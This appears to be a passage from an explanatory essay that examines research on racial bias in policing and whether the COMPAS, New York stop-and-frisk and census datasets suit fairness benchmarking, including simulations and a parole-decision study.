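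In the invented example, the two sides differ over the five Black people who experienced force in minor stops. If the records show which situations were serious, a researcher can compare serious stops only and find that officers used force on 30% of Black people and 20% of white people. That correctly measures bias in the decision to use force, but it leaves out those five people because there are no white people in minor stops to compare them with. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo count them as victims of discrimination, since officers would never have stopped them if they had been white.

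*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) replied to an early version of the criticism, which had said that such concerns "may be misplaced". The reply focused on subset ignorability and dismissed it as a "knife-edge" condition that holds only if separate biases happen to cancel exactly. *bias both ways*, a commentary on the exchange, instead describes the condition as a border. The usual methods underestimate discrimination in the use of force on one side of it, while on the other they can overestimate one type of discrimination and underestimate another even more severely.

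The critics' argument works best when two different people make the two decisions. Gaebler and colleagues accept that force is a harder case, because the officer who uses it is usually the one who made the stop and already knew the person's race. The argument therefore does little to justify the ordinary comparison on New York's records, but it does show that the problem need not affect every study of prosecutors or judges that begins with arrest records.

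Knox, Lowe and Mummolo calculate that researchers could directly estimate the total effect of race on police use of force in comparable circumstances if they also knew how many white people and how many people from minority groups officers encountered, including those they did not stop. Even New York's newer reports of lower-level encounters omit people an officer only watched.

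## Are the datasets fit to serve as benchmarks?

A benchmark is a shared dataset that researchers use to compare methods, in the hope that a method that does well on it will also do well elsewhere. That hope is reasonable only if the task resembles a real decision, the labels can be trusted, and the methods rank similarly on other data. The Florida data meets all three conditions poorly. The New York data has a better label and far more rows, but its records depend on whom the officers under scrutiny chose to stop and search.

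### Task, labels and rankings

Predicting rearrest over two years is a reasonable test of Northpointe's product, but it is a poor fit for a judge's decision about release because it covers too long a period and ignores missed court dates. Predicting whether someone has a weapon fits an officer's decision to frisk a person already stopped, but not the decision to stop them, because inputs such as the reasons ticked on the form don't exist until an officer has singled the person out.

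A weapon found in a search is also more direct evidence than an arrest, although nobody knows what people who weren't searched were carrying. The Florida label misses offences that never led to an arrest, and the usual versions of the file still contain recidivists ProPublica should have excluded.

Researchers can test whether fairness methods rank the same way on different datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) compared seven fairness methods and an unconstrained model on 44 datasets. They varied the protected attribute within each dataset to create 136 scenarios, and trained 5,440 models using five random splits per scenario. No method was consistently best, and the methods often changed a result by no more than 0.01.

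On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the three datasets that fairness researchers use most, three of the seven methods never came first on either of the study's two fairness measures. Each of those three methods came first on at least one dataset in the full collection, which is partly to be expected because more datasets give a method more chances to come first. But in a group of just five openly licensed datasets, all seven methods came first at least once. This shows that a paper's choice of datasets can decide which method looks best. It doesn't show which methods are better, because Simson and colleagues picked those five datasets for the differences in how the methods behaved on them.

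New York's records cover many precincts and years, so they could be a good test of whether a ranking of methods holds across them. But researchers have used the records to predict different outcomes (weapons, contraband and frisks) from very different selections of stops, and no shared ranking exists yet.

### The case against COMPAS as a generic benchmark

Bao and colleagues argue that a better result on the COMPAS data is weak evidence of fairness in court, even if the data contained no errors. They come from computer science, psychology and criminal justice practice, and ProPublica had interviewed one of them, Sarah Desmarais, for its investigation.

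One reason is that a score alone doesn't determine the recommendation. Each jurisdiction chooses which scores lead to which recommendations, and the predicted chance of rearrest for a "high-risk" defendant ranges from 10% to 42% across tools. Some jurisdictions ignore a tool's instructions. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, advise against using it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, which adopted it in 2015, recommended detention for people with the highest score.

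Judges make their own decisions after seeing a tool's recommendations. Some studies suggest that they depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although the effect on racial gaps in detention is unclear. Suppose a fairness method makes a tool flag 20% of the people in each group who would not reoffend. If judges detain everyone flagged in one group but release half of those flagged in the other, the rates of needless detention are 20% and 10%. An experiment on the COMPAS file would still record perfect equality, because it would compare only the flags.

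Bao and colleagues also object to arbitrary thresholds. Experimenters often flag anyone whose estimated risk is above one half, but real tools seldom estimate a risk that high. In a Kentucky study of the Public Safety Assessment, only 26% of the people with the highest score were rearrested. A well-calibrated model with the same range of risk would flag nobody at a threshold of one half, so its error rates would be identical for every group even though it would be useless.

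The task also involves value judgements. A model built to minimise new arrests favours detention, since people in jail have little opportunity to be arrested, and it gives no weight to rehabilitation or to the harm that jail does. Someone also has to decide whether to count convictions for conduct that is now legal and court dates missed many years ago. A researcher who uses the column of prior offences accepts decisions that other people have made. Bao and colleagues object to researchers taking a side on criminal justice reform without noticing, though they don't ask them to take a particular one. This is a good reason to state such choices openly, but a weaker reason to drop COMPAS, because data on loans and hiring involve value judgements too.

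The critics attribute the dataset's popularity to publishing incentives. Computer science conferences sometimes give authors less than a week to answer reviewers, and authors who need another experiment use free data that already includes people's race. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, a later paper that leaves it out risks rejection. Reviewers may know the algorithms better than they know the courts, so they miss mistakes. One critic had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk rating as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset labelled it "positive". This account draws on the critics' experience rather than a survey, but it fits how often the dataset appears.

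### Which objections apply to the New York stops?

Bao and colleagues wrote about risk assessment data, and only some of their points carry over:

| Objection to COMPAS | New York stops |
|---|---|
| Judges can ignore the score | Applies differently. Officers had no score to follow or ignore, but they decided who entered the data |
| Thresholds are arbitrary | Applies. Weapons are so rare that a threshold of one half would flag very few people |
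| The follow-up continues after the case has closed | Does not apply. The record ends with the stop |
| Officials recorded each person's race | Applies |
| The task contains value judgements | Applies with more force |
| Authors feel pressure to reuse the data | Applies weakly so far, since few fairness papers use it |

Bao and colleagues cite a study in which officers' descriptions of race were consistent only for people they labelled Black. Comparisons involving Hispanic people are therefore less reliable in both datasets.

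The value judgements matter more in New York because a federal court found in 2013 that officers had stopped many people unlawfully. A model that ranks those people by their chance of carrying a weapon doesn't assess whether the stops were lawful. It could help officers frisk fewer people, but some of the stops would still be unlawful even if the model were more accurate.

### What can defenders of COMPAS say?

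An old benchmark lets readers compare a new method with ten years of earlier results, but only loosely, because the COMPAS data exist in several versions. Simson and colleagues kept three, with 6,172, 4,743 and 11,757 rows, and rejected four other files. One of the rejected files was an unofficial copy from the website Kaggle, and two others each came from a single paper that didn't make clear how the file differed from ProPublica's original. An author who wants a proper comparison has to rerun the older methods on the same rows, and could do that with another dataset.

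Public access is a better argument for using the datasets. Researchers can spend years building the relationships they need to get criminal justice records, often under agreements that forbid sharing them. Anyone can download ProPublica's files, which allowed an outside economist to find the sampling error. However, Simson and colleagues found no licence for the COMPAS data and list New York's as "all rights reserved", so they left both out of their openly licensed collections.

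The data also works well in the classroom. In *The COMPAS case*, Rodà describes a course for computer science students at the University of Padua. It begins with ProPublica's paired photographs of a Black woman with a high score and a white man with a low one, which students often take as proof of discrimination. Rodà then shows them opposite cases from the same dataset. Later, the students calculate error rates and predictive values by race, and also find that 65% of flagged men but 52% of flagged women had a new arrest. The course ends by covering a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, and how considering a score differs from relying on it.

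Rodà writes that Black defendants' higher false positive rate reflects a smaller number of people without a new arrest, and not necessarily more false positives. This is mistaken, because false positives also made up a larger share of all Black defendants than of all white defendants. In the two-year file, the shares were 22% and 14%.

The strongest reply is that audits of COMPAS need this particular dataset. Rho and colleagues, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, both asked how race affects COMPAS scores, a question that can't be answered with census data. Bao and colleagues criticize papers that use the data to promote a new method, but they don't call for an end to research on criminal justice records. Audits still have to deal with the faults in the label.

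### Warnings and continued use

Some software developers have accepted the criticism. *COMPAS Dataset*, the documentation for the R package mlr3fairness, tells users not to benchmark new fairness algorithms or measures on the data, because the prediction task has little to do with the tasks that matter in risk assessment and because measurement errors differ between groups. The package still distributes the 6,172 rows to raise awareness of the problem. Fairlearn's *Datasets*, a guide to data with fairness problems, covers two census tasks, Boston house prices and hospital patients with diabetes, but not COMPAS. The data remains easy to find elsewhere. *Modified COMPAS dataset*, the documentation for another R package, describes the same 6,172 people and tells users to predict the recidivism column.

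New papers continue to use the COMPAS dataset. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) propose a method that lets judges, officials and other interested parties assign weights to eight fairness measures. They test it on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a health survey, and report that changing the weights reveals trade-offs between the measures. The COMPAS data are adequate for illustrating such trade-offs, which arise in any data with unequal base rates. But Rahman and colleagues also present a case study of judicial decisions as a guide to practical use, which the critics warn against.

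Narla claims that adjusting thresholds after training helps when the initial gap between groups is large and often harms when it is small. The claim rests on eight evaluations, so it depends less on COMPAS. Still, the study replaced the Adult dataset with newer census data because of published criticism, but kept the uncorrected COMPAS sample.

### Census tasks

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced a flaw in the Adult dataset and introduced a replacement, Folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. About 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than that, so a model could be right about most of them by always predicting no. When Ding and colleagues lowered the cut-off to around $25,000, equalising outcomes reduced accuracy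 much more. Papers that relied on Adult had therefore tended to understate how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer.

Folktables has five tasks, on income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and commuting time. Each comes in 255 versions, one for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The labels come from a survey that people must answer by law, and don't depend on police decisions. The samples are large, with 3.2 million people in the employment task for 2018 alone.

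Results from one state version do not always carry over to another. Adjusting thresholds to equalise the share of each racial group predicted to have a high income reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model that met this constraint in one state could fail it in another, although results were fairly stable from year to year. If income predictions vary this much between states, a finding from one Florida county is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

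Folktables fixes the problems of sample size and police labels, but its tasks don't resemble real decisions. Nobody decides whom to detain or hire by predicting from a census form whether a person earns over $50,000. Some tasks also leave little for a model to learn. When predicting whether young adults had stayed at the same address, a logistic regression was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for always giving the same answer. The data covers only the United States, and Ding and colleagues offer it for comparing methods, not for studying inequality itself.

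### The FairGround collection

Simson and colleagues released their 44 datasets as FairGround, with software that prepares and splits each one in a standard way. This removes much of the variation that arises when researchers prepare or split the same file differently. FairGround also includes smaller collections for researchers who can't test everything. An algorithm builds them by repeatedly adding the scenario on which the methods' results correlate least with their results on the scenarios already chosen.

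The main collection of five scenarios includes New York's stops, while COMPAS appears only in the larger version of 22. All three COMPAS scenarios use age as the protected attribute, one of them combined with sex. None uses race, although race made the data famous.

This selection makes a ranking more likely to hold up, but it doesn't test whether a task is realistic or a label is sound. The COMPAS files in FairGround include the violence file that wrongly omits people with non-violent new offences. The New York file's citation is dated 2012, when officers recorded 532,911 stops. But the file has 8,947 rows, exactly the total number of stops for 2021, so it probably contains the later electronic records. Simson and colleagues call their settings defaults rather than correct answers, and warn against a benchmarking culture that reduces fairness to numbers.

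### Simulations with a known truth

Bao and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask for well-designed simulations when an author has added COMPAS only to include a real-world experiment. In a simulation, the researcher knows who reoffended as well as who was arrested, and so can train a method on arrests and test it on reoffending.

In the earlier example, two groups reoffend equally often, but police catch more of the reoffenders in group A than in group B. The tool's true false positive rate was 30% in both groups, but measured by arrests it was 37% in A and 43% in B. A fairness method that withdraws 15% of group B's flags at random brings both measured rates to 37%, so it would count as a success on real records. The simulation shows that the method also lowers group B's true false positive rate to 25.5% and raises its false negative rate from 30% to 40.5%, so the groups' true error rates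 are no longer equal.

The weakness of simulations is that the researcher also decides how the police behave. If group A's offenders were instead more likely to escape arrest, the same adjustment would have different effects. Simulations are best for finding the conditions under which a method fails, but real data is still needed to learn whether those conditions occur.

### Synthetic profiles with equal base rates

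Another option is to edit the COMPAS data instead of replacing it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure bias in people who decide on parole, without the racial differences in the original records. They sampled defendants evenly by race, sex and whether they reoffended, then copied each criminal history to the other combinations of race and sex. For instance, they copied the history of a 39-year-old white woman charged with battery to a white man of 24, a Black woman of 54 and a Black man of 31. All four have the same charge and record, and none reoffended.

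Base rates are therefore equal across races by construction, and race cannot be inferred from criminal history. But each copy has a new age and keeps the original person's outcome. Younger defendants reoffend more, so a participant who sensibly considers age will sometimes be marked wrong for it. Age can also still produce a racial gap, because the new ages come from real defendants of the matching race and sex, and Black defendants in the data tend to be younger. The study also treats recorded reoffending as the truth and assumes it would have been the same had the person been of another race.

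Daish and colleagues asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with simulated AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias. The advice was right exactly half the time. Average accuracy stayed at about 60%, but the racial gap in wrongful denials of parole shrank. The researchers concluded that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided judgement.

The number of questions offers another explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts, and a gap calculated from very few decisions is large by chance. The last row below shows the average gap to expect from people who wrongly deny parole 40% of the time, whatever the candidate's race:

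| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates of each race who did not reoffend | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Racial gap in the study | 40 points | 20 points | 17 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 36 points | 27 points | 19 points |

Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers of questions had no significant effect in a simulation run before the study. But chance alone would produce most of the decline, so the study is weak evidence that the charts reduced bias.
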